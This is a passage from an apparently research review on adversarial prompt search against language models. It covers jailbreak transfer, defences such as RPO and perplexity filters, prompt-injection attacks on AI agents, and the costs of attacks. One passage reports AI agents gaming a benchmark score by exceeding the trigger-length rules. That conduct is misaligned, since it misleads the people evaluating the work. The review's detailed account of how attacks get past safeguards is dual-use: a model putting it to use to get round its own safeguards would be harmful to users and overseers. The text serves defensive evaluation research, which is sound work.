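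Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, saw the same asymmetry with GCG. Suffixes from a version of Llama 3.2 worked better on the more vulnerable Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. The team also generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models to see why a suffix made for one request works on another. A model's refusal direction is the difference between its average activations for harmful and harmless requests. A suffix transferred more often if it pushed the activations strongly away from this direction, and if the new request activated the direction only weakly without the suffix. Similarity in meaning between the two requests made little difference.

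Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested how 33 kinds of jailbreak transferred between 20 open models. Jailbreaks that were strong on one model were more likely to work on another if the two models represented harmless prompts similarly. They measured this similarity by how often both models placed the same prompts close together in their internal representations. They then trained models to imitate a target's answers to harmless instructions. This made the models' internal representations more similar to the target's, and attacks found on the imitators transferred better. That result fits the early explanation for Vicuna's success against OpenAI's models.

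Similarity may be a less reliable guide for GCG. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between similarity and transfer within model families, but −0.34 across families. It uses a different measure of similarity, so the two studies are hard to compare directly.

Wertheizer and colleagues used the connection to build a defence. They trained each protected model to represent harmful requests differently from another model, with other training goals to preserve its ordinary answers. The training needed no examples of attacks. On five models, it cut the success rate of transferred GCG attacks to 1.1% or less, from 36% for Mistral. The defence gave only partial protection against attacks tuned on the defended model. TAP still succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama 3, compared with 50% without the defence.

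Many of the evil twins that Melamed and colleagues found for ordinary prompts on Vicuna also worked on other companies' models. This suggests that an unreadable prompt can carry over well when the new model is not trained to refuse the request, although the models and measures differ from those in the jailbreak studies.

### What is shared and what is specific to attack

The search procedure carries over best of the four parts of the common formula. Token-swapping methods ranked in nearly the same order on jailbreaks and index poisoning, and methods that had been improved on random tokens also worked on prompt injection. The evidence is weaker for ordinary prompt writing, which has no comparable ranking, and the order can change when a language model proposes whole prompts.

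Many of the constraints on which token sequences are allowed also carry over. A length limit works the same way in any search, and so does a check that the tokens stay the same when converted to text and back. Requiring readable text is useful in both cases for different reasons, since a person tuning a prompt wants to understand it and an attacker may want to get it past a filter.

Text steering and jailbreak attacks use a loss of the same form, but an attacker has to guess which words will lead to the wanted answer, so better ways to guess those words are mostly useful for attacks.

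Attacks differ most from other uses in the model they target. When someone tunes a prompt, the model usually attempts the task, but an attacker faces a model that its developer has trained to refuse and can retrain. A better search procedure may also work on the retrained model, but the attacker may have to run the search again, and the old triggers and target strings may no longer work.

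## Red-teaming and defence with the same search

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A developer can red-team a model by running the same search before an attacker does, then retrain the model on whatever the search finds. Defenders also use discrete search to measure what a model has memorized, recognize stolen copies and write prompts that make a model harder to jailbreak.

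### Finding failures and training on them

Automatic search can find failures that nobody would think to test for, as Jones and colleagues did with ARCA. How many it finds depends on the strength of the search. In one experiment in *Claudini*, AI agents designed attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe so that other systems can block the unsafe ones. The final test used 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published method got 19 of them labelled as safe, and the best agent-designed method got 32. OpenAI had already released this model, but a developer could run the same test before release. With only the published methods, the developer would have found fewer failures.

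Developers can also use such failures for adversarial training. Training on HotFlip's misleading news stories had made a classifier more resistant to HotFlip, but not to other attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the benefit extends to new attacks, using Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection. An attack with fixed wording succeeded 35% of the time on the ordinary Llama model and 5% on Meta-SecAlign. An adaptive attack, which changes to suit the defence, succeeded 100% and 96% of the time, respectively. The training did slow the attacker, raising the median number of tries before a success from 14 to 37.

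Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on weak or precomputed attacks also failed to generalize. Searching for new attacks against the current model throughout training worked better, but it protected only against the kinds of attack included. This approach is slow for text because a single GCG search can take an hour or more.

### Measuring memorized text

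Copyright holders and regulators may want to know whether a model has stored a particular text. An obvious test is to give the model the first half and see whether it writes the second, but a developer can defeat this test by telling the model not to quote. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, instead look for the shortest prompt that makes the model produce the text exactly:

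compression ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

Under one definition, a text is memorized if the ratio of its length to the length of the prompt that produces it, both in tokens, is above 1. If a four-token prompt produces a 24-token quotation, the ratio is 6, and most of the quotation must have come from the model's weights.

A counting argument supports the threshold. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000 times as many ten-token texts as prompts shorter than ten tokens. Each prompt produces only one text under greedy decoding, so these shorter prompts can produce at most about one in 50,000 of the ten-token texts. A random ten-token text is therefore very unlikely to pass the test.

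The search starts by running GCG on five random tokens. If GCG finds a prompt that works, the search tries again with one token fewer; otherwise, it tries with five more. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with public training data, almost half of a set of famous quotations had a ratio above 1. None of the 100 random strings or the sampled sentences from news articles published after the model's training did.

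Schwarzschild and colleagues also examined a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Triggers that pushed the model towards agreeing to answer still elicited 50% of the correct answers to questions about the books, compared with 57% before that training. Using the compression test, they found nearly as much memorized text as before.

GCG may miss the shortest prompt, so the test can overlook memorized text. The test can also give a high ratio to text that the model computes rather than remembers, such as the numbers from 1 to 1,000.

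### Recognizing a copied model

A company may suspect that someone else's chatbot secretly runs on its model. Asking the chatbot is unreliable, since some models misidentify themselves and a system prompt can instruct any model to give a false answer. *TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) uses GCG to create a fingerprint, a response that identifies the model. It searches for a suffix that, when added to a request for a random number, makes the company's model answer with a chosen number, such as 314. A different model should be unaffected by the suffix and give some other number. If it chose evenly from 1,000 numbers, it would match by chance 0.1% of the time.

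The search initially put the answer in the suffix as digits, words or Roman numerals. Any model might have copied it, so Gubri and colleagues filtered out digits and number words. After a single question, their method identified the right model more than 95% of the time and falsely identified another model as the right one less than 0.2% of the time.

Someone who copies a model may also retrain or compress it, which could change its answer. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, designed their method, LLMPrint, to survive such changes. Each of its triggers makes the model slightly prefer one randomly chosen token over another as the first word of its reply. The main part of the loss is:

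−log σ(m) + α|m|

Here m is the logit of the preferred token minus the logit of the other, σ maps m to a value between 0 and 1, and α is a weight. The first term rewards the preference and the second keeps it small. If α is 0.2, their sum is lowest when m is about 1.4, which makes the preferred token four times as likely as the other. A small preference is less likely to appear in an unrelated model by chance. Another term keeps the remaining tokens unlikely, so that they do not displace the pair after retraining. In tests on five base models and about 700 modified versions, LLMPrint detected most of the copies with almost no false positives and outperformed TRAP.

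A dishonest host can filter out the owner's test questions. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, point out that GCG's triggers look like gibberish, so a perplexity filter detects them easily. On two fingerprinting schemes of this type, ProfLingo and RoFL, their filter stopped every test question from identifying the model while barely affecting ordinary users. A newer scheme called SRAF hides its triggers in tables to get past such filters, according to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025).

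### Searching for a protective prompt

A service can add its own text to every request, out of the user's control. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, searched for a text that would make a model keep refusing even when the request contains a jailbreak. Their method, RPO, has two connected goals:

choose d to minimize −log P(refusal | a, d)

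where a minimizes −log P(harmful target string | a, d)

Here d is the defensive text and a is the request after the attacker has changed it. Both lines use the loss of an ordinary jailbreak search, but the defender's target string is a refusal. The attack depends on the defence, so RPO alternates between improving one and updating the other:

1. Add the current defensive text to 25 harmful requests.
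2. Every 50 steps, try three jailbreaks on these requests: a GCG suffix, a PAIR rewrite and a handwritten prompt. Create new GCG and PAIR attacks with the defensive text in place, and continue with whichever of the three makes the harmful target strings most likely.
3. Improve the defensive text with a GCG-style step, which tests 64 token swaps and keeps the one that makes the refusals most likely.

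After 500 steps on Llama-2-7B, this produced a 20-token defensive text. Finding it took about an eighth of the computation needed for a GCG jailbreak, probably because the model already tends to refuse. The text also worked on other models. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, it cut PAIR's success rate from 50% to 6% on GPT-4 and from 82% to 16% on Vicuna-13B. GCG's success rate fell to zero on all six models tested. Handwritten jailbreaks still succeeded 70% of the time on Vicuna, down from 79%.

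The gains were smaller on HarmBench, a larger set of requests, where four of the six attacks were new to RPO. The attacks' average success rate fell from 48.0% to 29.6% on Vicuna and from 19.2% to 15.7% on GPT-4. The defensive text also slightly lowered the quality of ordinary conversation, and the model sometimes mentioned the strange text in its replies.

Zhou and colleagues also let the attacker optimize against the finished RPO defence. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna rose only from 16% to 20%, and GCG's from 0% to 1%. They described RPO as resistant to adaptive attacks, though they warned that stronger attacks might break it.

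In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that a gradient attack succeeded against RPO 96% of the time, and an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning 98% of the time. The gradient attack was standard GCG, which Zhou and colleagues had also tried. The two teams used different requests, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of compute, so it is unclear why their results differed. The earlier result was nevertheless weak evidence of how well RPO would resist a determined attacker.

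### Why choosing first is a disadvantage

RPO's defensive text stays the same once the service starts using it, while an attacker can keep searching until something works. Suppose there are only two possible defensive texts and two attacks, with these success rates:

| Defensive text | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 5% | 90% |
| Text 2 | 80% | 10% |

If the attacker chooses first, the defender can pick the text that works best against that attack, and the attack succeeds at most 10% of the time. If the defender chooses first, the attacker picks the better attack and succeeds at least 80% of the time. Testing a defence on a fixed list of known jailbreaks is like making the attacker choose first.

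More generally, for any set of defences d and attacks a with success rate S(d, a):

min over d of max over a of S(d, a) ≥ max over a of min over d of S(d, a)

The left side is the success rate when the defender chooses first, and it is never lower than the right side, which is the success rate when the attacker chooses first.

RPO updates the attacks during its search to account for how an attacker would respond, but it uses only three types of attack and updates them every 50 steps. The final text can still be weak against a different attack or a longer search of the same kind.

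Choosing one of the texts at random for each conversation would help somewhat. With the best mix of the two texts in the example, either attack would succeed about 46% of the time. An attacker with three independent tries would still have about an 84% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Filters for unreadable text

A perplexity filter detects the gibberish that a search such as GCG tends to produce, not harmful intent. Zhou and colleagues found that on Vicuna the filter cut GCG's success rate from 58% to 1%. It barely affected readable attacks there, with PAIR's rate going from 82% to 81% and the rate for handwritten jailbreaks staying at 79%. On GPT-3.5, however, PAIR's rate fell from 76% to 15%, an exception among the six models.

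GCG's text is unreadable because its loss rewards only the target string. An attacker can add a penalty for high perplexity. With this change, GCG succeeded on 14% of requests to Vicuna despite the filter, compared with 58% originally, so the filter still made this particular search less effective.

COLD-Attack reduced that drawback by reusing the fluency term from COLD, a text-steering method. It roughly matched GCG's success rate on Llama 2 with readable suffixes that had a perplexity of only 25. A filter strict enough to block such suffixes would probably block many ordinary requests too.

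### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, including RPO. Three changed the prompt, three retrained the model, four used a separate detector, and two relied on information hidden from the attacker. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks raised most of the rates above 90%.

The table shows results for seven of the defences on simulated office and travel tasks, in which the attacker tries to make an AI agent take an unwanted action. The fixed attack always uses the same wording, and the adaptive attack is the search in which a language model proposes new injections. The last column shows how often the agent completed its ordinary tasks.

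| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
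| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so only the adaptive attack shows how the defences differ on that model. Spotlighting, which marks part of the prompt to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text, cut the adaptive attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% but made almost no difference on Gemini. PIGuard gave the most protection on Gemini, but it stopped the agent from completing nearly half of its ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

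In the parallel contest, more than 500 people together defeated every challenge, including the defended ones. Most attempts failed. For example, 0.3% succeeded on one version of GPT-5 Mini protected by Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. At that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

Nasr and colleagues describe gradient methods for text as "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly with whole texts. They used gradients against only one defence, RPO. Simple gradient programs were far better than people at breaking defences for image classifiers, but skilled people often do better than the programs against language models, as they did in the contest. Nasr and colleagues therefore advise researchers who propose a defence to spend some time trying to break it by hand and to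 make it easy for others to try.

Nasr and colleagues left out of their study systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads untrusted material, because in most of the test scenarios the attack could not change the plan. These systems work only for some tasks, since an agent often needs to read something before it can decide what to do.

### How strong a test should be

A failed attack is good evidence for a defence only if the attack would probably have broken a weak one. Suppose half of all new defences are sound, and an attack never breaks a sound one. If the attack breaks 30% of weak defences, a defence that survives it has a 59% chance of being sound. That chance rises to 95% if the attack breaks 95% of weak defences.

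Ben-Tov and Sharif warn that common benchmarks may give false assurance because many still use GCG rather than stronger methods such as PAL.

*Claudini* proposes that any new defence should at least be tested against attacks designed by AI agents. Security researchers already accept that an attack should be adapted to the defence, but adapting one by hand takes skill and time. An agent can read about a defence, write an attack, run it and try again. The agents mostly reworked published methods, so a defence that fails this test is vulnerable to ideas that were already public.

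One objection is the amount of compute required. In the GPT-OSS-Safeguard experiment, 100 rounds of development at 10¹⁵ FLOPs each took 10¹⁷ FLOPs, not counting the compute used to run the agent. That is about a third of the compute allowed for a single attack in the final test. The final test takes more compute because each method has to attack every request separately. Ben-Tov and Sharif needed about an hour on a workstation GPU for one GCG run on a 12-billion-parameter model, so testing one method on 40 requests would take about 40 hours. A large company could manage that, but a small research group might struggle to test several methods on several models.

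Overfitting is harder to avoid. In one run, the agents ran out of legitimate improvements and began gaming the score, for example by making the trigger longer than the rules allowed and trying many random starting points. Their scores improved, but the attacks did no better on new requests. A developer could similarly tune a defence until it passes one benchmark. Nasr and colleagues therefore warn against treating automated attacks as a target for defences.

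The result would also depend on the agent. GLM-5.1, unlike Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, did not match automatic tuning of the published methods. A claim that a defence survived agent-designed attacks would mean little unless it named the agent, its starting methods and its compute budget. *Claudini*'s agents designed only white-box token searches, so a defence could withstand those attacks and still fail against a person writing ordinary sentences.

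A realistic attacker may not have the access or money that these tests assume. Most users of a hosted model can't compute its gradients, and a provider may suspend an account after dozens of suspicious requests. Nasr and colleagues chose to test whether a defence can be broken at all, without measuring how hard it is to break. They argue that a defence that fails after a day of computing on a GPU cluster does not offer the kind of security that cryptography does.

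That is a reasonable standard for someone who claims that a defence is robust. A company deciding whether to use one also needs to know how much it slows an attacker down. On GPT-5 Mini, MELON reduced the adaptive attack's success rate only from 75% to 71%, but the median number of tries before a success rose from 58 to 110. That increase could matter much more to a provider that monitors repeated attempts than to one that does not.

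## Whether better steering makes attacks cheaper

Better search methods have reduced the effort needed to attack a model that hasn't changed, but new safeguards have made some hosted models much harder to attack. The effort an attack takes in a given year reflects both changes, so it is weak evidence by itself of what better steering contributed.

### Cost per success

The cost of an attack depends on the price of each attempt and on how often attempts work:

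C = c / p

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so the average cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by p. At $0.10 per attempt and a 1% success rate, a success costs $10 on average.

Suppose a better steering method halves the price of an attempt to $0.05, while new safeguards cut the success rate to 0.1%. A success now costs $50, five times as much as before, although the steering method did make each attempt cheaper. These are the costs for all four combinations:

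| Search method | Old safeguards, 1% success | New safeguards, 0.1% success |
|---|---|---|
| Old, $0.10 per attempt | $10 | $100 |
| New, $0.05 per attempt | $5 | $50 |

The new search halves the cost, but tracking prices over time shows only the rise from $10 to $50. A researcher has to run both searches against the same model to see the reduction.

Some attacks also have a setup cost, such as finding a universal jailbreak that works on many requests. If F is the setup cost and n is the number of successes that follow, the average cost is:

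C = F / n + c / p

If a universal jailbreak costs $700 to find and then works on 80% of requests, and each request costs $0.10, the average cost over 1,000 successes is about 83 cents. The price of finding a universal jailbreak is therefore not comparable with the price of getting one forbidden answer.

### Counting computation, queries and dollars

Researchers have measured attack costs in FLOPs, queries, dollars and hours of expert work, and the choice can change which attack looks cheapest.

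Counting FLOPs makes it possible to compare attacks that work in very different ways. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) adds up the computation performed by the target, the judge and any attacker model. It tests GCG, PAIR and a program that picks at random from eight jailbreak templates. The table gives the average computation per request, in trillions of FLOPs, at the point where each attack had worked on half of the requests.

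| Target | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.4 | 33.9 | 173.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2 | 31.3 | Not reached |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

GCG needed 20 times as much computation on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, while the templates needed 2.8 times as much. Much of GCG's increase came from model size, because a model with about 15 times as many parameters needs about 15 times as much computation for each pass. In the formula, c rose by a larger factor than p fell. The templates' computation rose less partly because it includes running a judge model that stayed the same size. GCG's success rate within ten steps fell from 99% to 73%, but a standard GCG search has 500 steps.

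The last two rows show that safety training can increase the computation one attack needs and reduce the computation another needs. Templates and PAIR took more computation against Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, than against the original. But GCG succeeded on half of the requests against Qwen3-4B-SafeRL and did not reach that rate against the original. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the extra training used attacks in natural language, which did not prepare the model for GCG's odd strings.

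FLOPs are hard to count for a hosted model, because its size is usually secret. They also don't reflect the risk that the provider will notice the attack and suspend the account. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts queries to the target. It compares 11 attacks with a limit of 100 queries per request. One of them, Best-of-N jailbreaking, tries random alterations of a request until one works. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP had a higher success rate than Best-of-N after five queries (60.5% compared with 43.5%), but a lower one after 100 (91.5% compared with 96.0%).

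Both attacks stopped at their first success, so they often needed far fewer than 100 queries. Best-of-N averaged 27.4 queries per request and TAP averaged 16.2. Dividing by the success rates gives 28.5 queries per success for Best-of-N and 17.7 for TAP. TAP therefore needed fewer queries per success, even at the budget where its success rate was lower. But TAP also has to run an attacker model to write its prompts, and Best-of-N doesn't. ReNeLLM needed the fewest queries of any attack, averaging 3.9 per request over five targets, but it called its attacker model many times.

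He and colleagues then combined parts of existing attacks into one that needed few queries and few calls to an attacker model. It succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5, a 2025 model, within 20 queries each, and made about seven attacker-model calls per request.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimate the cost of attacks in dollars. They call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the test requests in one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026 they tested leading hosted models with 1,000 random combinations of 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. They also tried 500 combinations put together by an experienced red-teamer.

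| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert's choices | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound. If this kind of search can find a universal jailbreak at all, the attacker will probably have to spend at least that much. Grok 4.5 has the same bound for biology, where the random search also found nothing, so the figure partly reflects the size of the test.

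The estimate for a single domain also uses C = c / p, with further corrections, but an attempt now means testing one combination of techniques on many requests. The hypothetical attacker tries each combination on eight requests and runs the full test of 103 only if at least half of them work. The median cost over the five domains is $164 for Grok 4.5 and $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the quick test, the costs would be $925 and about $3,300. The prompts and models are the same in both calculations, so the quick test alone makes the attack about six times cheaper on Grok 4.5 and eight times cheaper on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

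Expertise made a larger difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The dollar figures don't include the expert's time or the cost of building the toolkit. Timm and colleagues also didn't test GCG or other searches that adapt to the target's replies, because running them on so many requests would have been too expensive. They note that such searches can be especially effective against the best-defended models.

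### Falling costs on a fixed model

Open-weight models are useful for measuring the effect of better search because their published weights never change. Llama-2-7B-Chat has been a common target since 2023, and attacks on it now take much less compute than they did then.

GCG spends most of its computation running the target on 512 candidate texts at each step. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, leave most of this work to GPT-2, a much smaller model. GPT-2 scores all 512 candidates, while the target scores only a small random sample. The program then measures how well the two models agree on that sample:

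α = (1 + ρ) / 2

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation between the two models' rankings. The agreement α is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if one is the reverse of the other. The program keeps the (1 − α) × 512 / R candidates that GPT-2 ranks highest, where R is a fixed setting, and runs the target on those. With R = 8 and α = 0.75, the target scores only 16 candidates in addition to the sample.

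The idea comes from speculative sampling, in which a small model speeds up ordinary text generation by drafting tokens for a larger one to check. Zhao and colleagues also tried simulated annealing, a decades-old optimization technique that sometimes accepts a worse text so the search doesn't get stuck. The table gives their results for single requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat on one Nvidia A100. The last column applies the cost formula to a full 500-step search.

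| Method | Seconds per step | Success rate | Minutes per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 9.2 | 69% | 111 |
| GCG with annealing | 2.7 | 68% | 33 |
| Probe sampling | 2.6 | 81% | 27 |
| Probe sampling with annealing | 1.6 | 74% | 18 |

At a GPU rental price of $2 an hour, the cost per success would fall from about $3.70 to $0.60. The success rates come from searching the replies for refusal phrases, so an answer that is actually harmful probably costs more.

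Annealing alone cut the computation GCG needed to less than a third, so a good part of the saving came from a general optimization technique that isn't specific to language models. Probe sampling also sped up ordinary prompt optimization, by a factor of 1.8 for AutoPrompt and 2.4 for APE.

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, instead save time on the gradient. They predict it with a simple linear formula from intermediate values that the target computes while processing a text. The program still measures each candidate's true loss, so a bad prediction can waste a step but can't make a candidate score better than it should. With this change, GCG produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successful attacks per second on Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B.

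The two speed-ups probably don't multiply. An ordinary GCG search took about five to ten seconds in Ciosek and colleagues' work, but 500 steps took more than an hour in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The gradient is a tiny part of the work in a standard search, so predicting it would save little. The attacker also has to refit the formula for each new model.

On one of the two sets of requests, neither version of GCG ever succeeded against Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model. Reducing the compute needed for each attempt doesn't help if the probability of success is zero.

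Other comparisons on unchanged models also show attacks becoming more efficient. COLD-Attack took less time than GCG, diffusion models wrote jailbreaks with far less computation than the competing searches, and the AI agents in *Claudini* reached lower losses with the same amount of computation. Together, these results are good evidence that the same attack on the same open model now takes less time or computation. Much of the evidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024, and it is weaker for hosted models with several layers of defence.

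### From steering method to attack

Some of these savings came from methods that researchers had first developed for harmless purposes:

| Method for ordinary use | Related attack | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt, 2020 | GCG, 2023 | 3 years |
| COLD, 2022 | COLD-Attack, 2024 | 2 years |
| Large diffusion language models, 2025 | Filling in prompts for jailbreaks, 2025 | Under a year |
| GEPA, 2025 | Nasr and colleagues' search for prompt injections, 2025 | Under a year |

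The table can't show whether attackers now adopt steering methods faster than they used to, because it includes only methods that had already led to attacks. A steering method from 2025 that takes three years to become an attack won't appear until 2028, so recent methods can appear only with short delays. The delays would therefore seem to shrink even if the speed of adoption hadn't changed.

The early delays also occurred because jailbreaks had little to attack when AutoPrompt and COLD came out. Chat models trained to refuse harmful requests became widely available only in late 2022, and GCG appeared less than a year later.

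Methods have also moved from attacks to steering. AutoPrompt, a steering method, built on two earlier attacks, HotFlip and universal triggers. Someone could have built GCG from those attacks without AutoPrompt, so AutoPrompt may not have mattered much to GCG's development.

Several advances in steering did not make attacks easier, at least at first. In 2023, PEZ recovered good prompts from pictures but seldom worked as a jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues suggest that safety training and the size of modern models make continuous relaxations harder to convert into working text. A year after PEZ, relaxations by Geisler and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues worked much better, so a failure to transfer from steering to attacks can be temporary.

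Soft prompts have a more lasting limitation, since nobody can type them into a chat window. FUDGE and sequential Monte Carlo steering require control of the decoder, so making them more efficient would not give an outsider a direct way to attack a hosted model.

The successes and failures above show that better steering can make attacks cheaper, but not how often it does.

### Rising costs on defended systems

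The best evidence that attacks can be made to take more work comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. For biological misuse requests, that time rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours, roughly 40-fold, between two models released six months apart. A publicly known attack worked on the earlier model, while the later one required a new and complex attack. Once found, the jailbreaks were almost equally effective, with success rates of 98% and 89%, so in the formula the safeguards raised the setup cost F and left p nearly the same.

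At $100 an hour for the expert's time, the setup cost would have risen from about $17 to $700. That might deter someone who wants one answer, but it is a small expense for someone planning thousands of requests. A novice would need far longer than the Institute's experts, so setup would effectively cost most people more.

The increase compares two models, in one of the most heavily defended categories. The Institute also found large differences at about the same time:

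- Jailbreaking one model took about 10 minutes for other kinds of misuse and five hours for biological misuse.
- For biological misuse, a universal jailbreak took about 30 minutes on one company's recent model and around ten times as long on another's.
- An open-weight model took about 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one.

The Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. More capable models were not much harder to attack. In data from a public contest, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The Institute attributes improvements in robustness mainly to the effort companies put into their defences, such as separate models that monitor conversations.

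In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's tests, Davies calls time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric". The result depends on who does the work and what they already know. If the testers improved between the two tests, the 40-fold increase understates how much stronger the defences became. The figure measures expert effort, so automated search could have become more efficient over the same six months without changing it. Davies expects both sides to keep improving, because the testers have answered each advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks.

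Newer figures are mixed. In the July 2026 tests by Timm and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 resisted all 1,500 combinations, as did their predecessors, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more vulnerable.

A model that resists a fixed set of combinations can still fail against a determined expert. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing up to the launch. Some took only hours to find, though the testers had extensive inside access that ordinary users lack. In February 2026, Davies and colleagues at the Institute announced that automated search had also defeated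 deployed safeguards.

Developers can also accidentally reduce the compute an attack needs. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested successive training stages of Tulu 3, a family of open models. To succeed on half of the requests, templates needed 52.4 trillion FLOPs per request after the first stage of instruction training and 25.7 trillion after the last. The later stages aimed mostly at other abilities, and they seem to have made the models less likely to refuse.

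### How success grows with more attempts

The formula C = c / p uses the same p for every request, but some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. As an attacker keeps trying, the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain, so each further success takes more attempts on average than the last.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, describes this with a model from the physics of glass, in which particles escape from traps of different depths. For one request and one random alteration of it, the probability that a reply is harmful is:

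p = e^(−α − η/T)

α is the request's basic resistance, η is an extra barrier that varies randomly between alterations, and T is the sampling temperature. With α = 3, η = 1 and T = 1, p is 1.8%. With η = 0, it rises to 5%. Five parameters describe a set of requests: the average and spread of α, the average and spread of how strongly requests respond to alterations, and the correlation between α and that response.

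Averaging over alterations gives each request a single effective barrier E, and the expected number of attempts is e^E. These are the numbers that follow from Biroli's estimates for two Qwen models:

| Request | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 22 attempts | 81 attempts |
| One standard deviation harder | 37 attempts | 473 attempts |
| Two standard deviations harder | 65 attempts | About 2,750 attempts |

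Biroli adjusted the strength of the alterations separately for each model, so the table doesn't show which one is safer. The spread between requests can matter more than the average. On the larger model, the typical request takes about four times as many attempts as on the smaller one, but the hardest request in the table takes more than 40 times as many. The average number of attempts per success can therefore be a poor guide to the requests a defender worries about most.

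Earlier studies described success under repeated sampling as a power law, in which the failure rate falls by the same factor each time the number of attempts grows tenfold. Biroli finds that this factor grows with the number of attempts. A power law fitted to the first 100 attempts would therefore underestimate how often an attack succeeds after 10,000. The five-parameter model, fitted to at most 100 alterations per request, predicted the results for 10,000.

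The tests covered five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most tests added random noise to the token embeddings, which a user of a hosted model can't do, but altering characters produced the same pattern. The statistical model assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't apply to GCG or PAIR, which use the results of earlier attempts. It therefore can't predict how much a better search would save.

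Attackers can also spend more computation on each attempt. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite Howe and colleagues (2025) as evidence that more attack compute predictably raises the success rate, while larger models are not consistently harder to attack. This puts a defender who relies on model size at a disadvantage. If a larger model costs 15 times as much to run, the provider pays the extra cost on every ordinary request, while the attacker pays it only during the attack. A cheap filter that cuts p to a tenth of its value would raise the attacker's cost by nearly as much and add little to the provider's.

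### What a real forecast would need

None of these studies tests in advance whether a new steering method will reduce the resources attacks need. Biroli's extrapolation comes closest because it predicts results that were not used to fit the model, but it only covers making more attempts with the same attack.

A proper test would begin with a list of ten recent steering methods, made before anyone had turned them into attacks. Forecasters would then commit to a prediction, for example that within a year at least three of the methods will halve the compute needed per successful attack. Methods that nobody adapted would count as failures. The test would also need a comparison group, such as general improvements in optimization, because simulated annealing reduced GCG's compute without any advance in steering.

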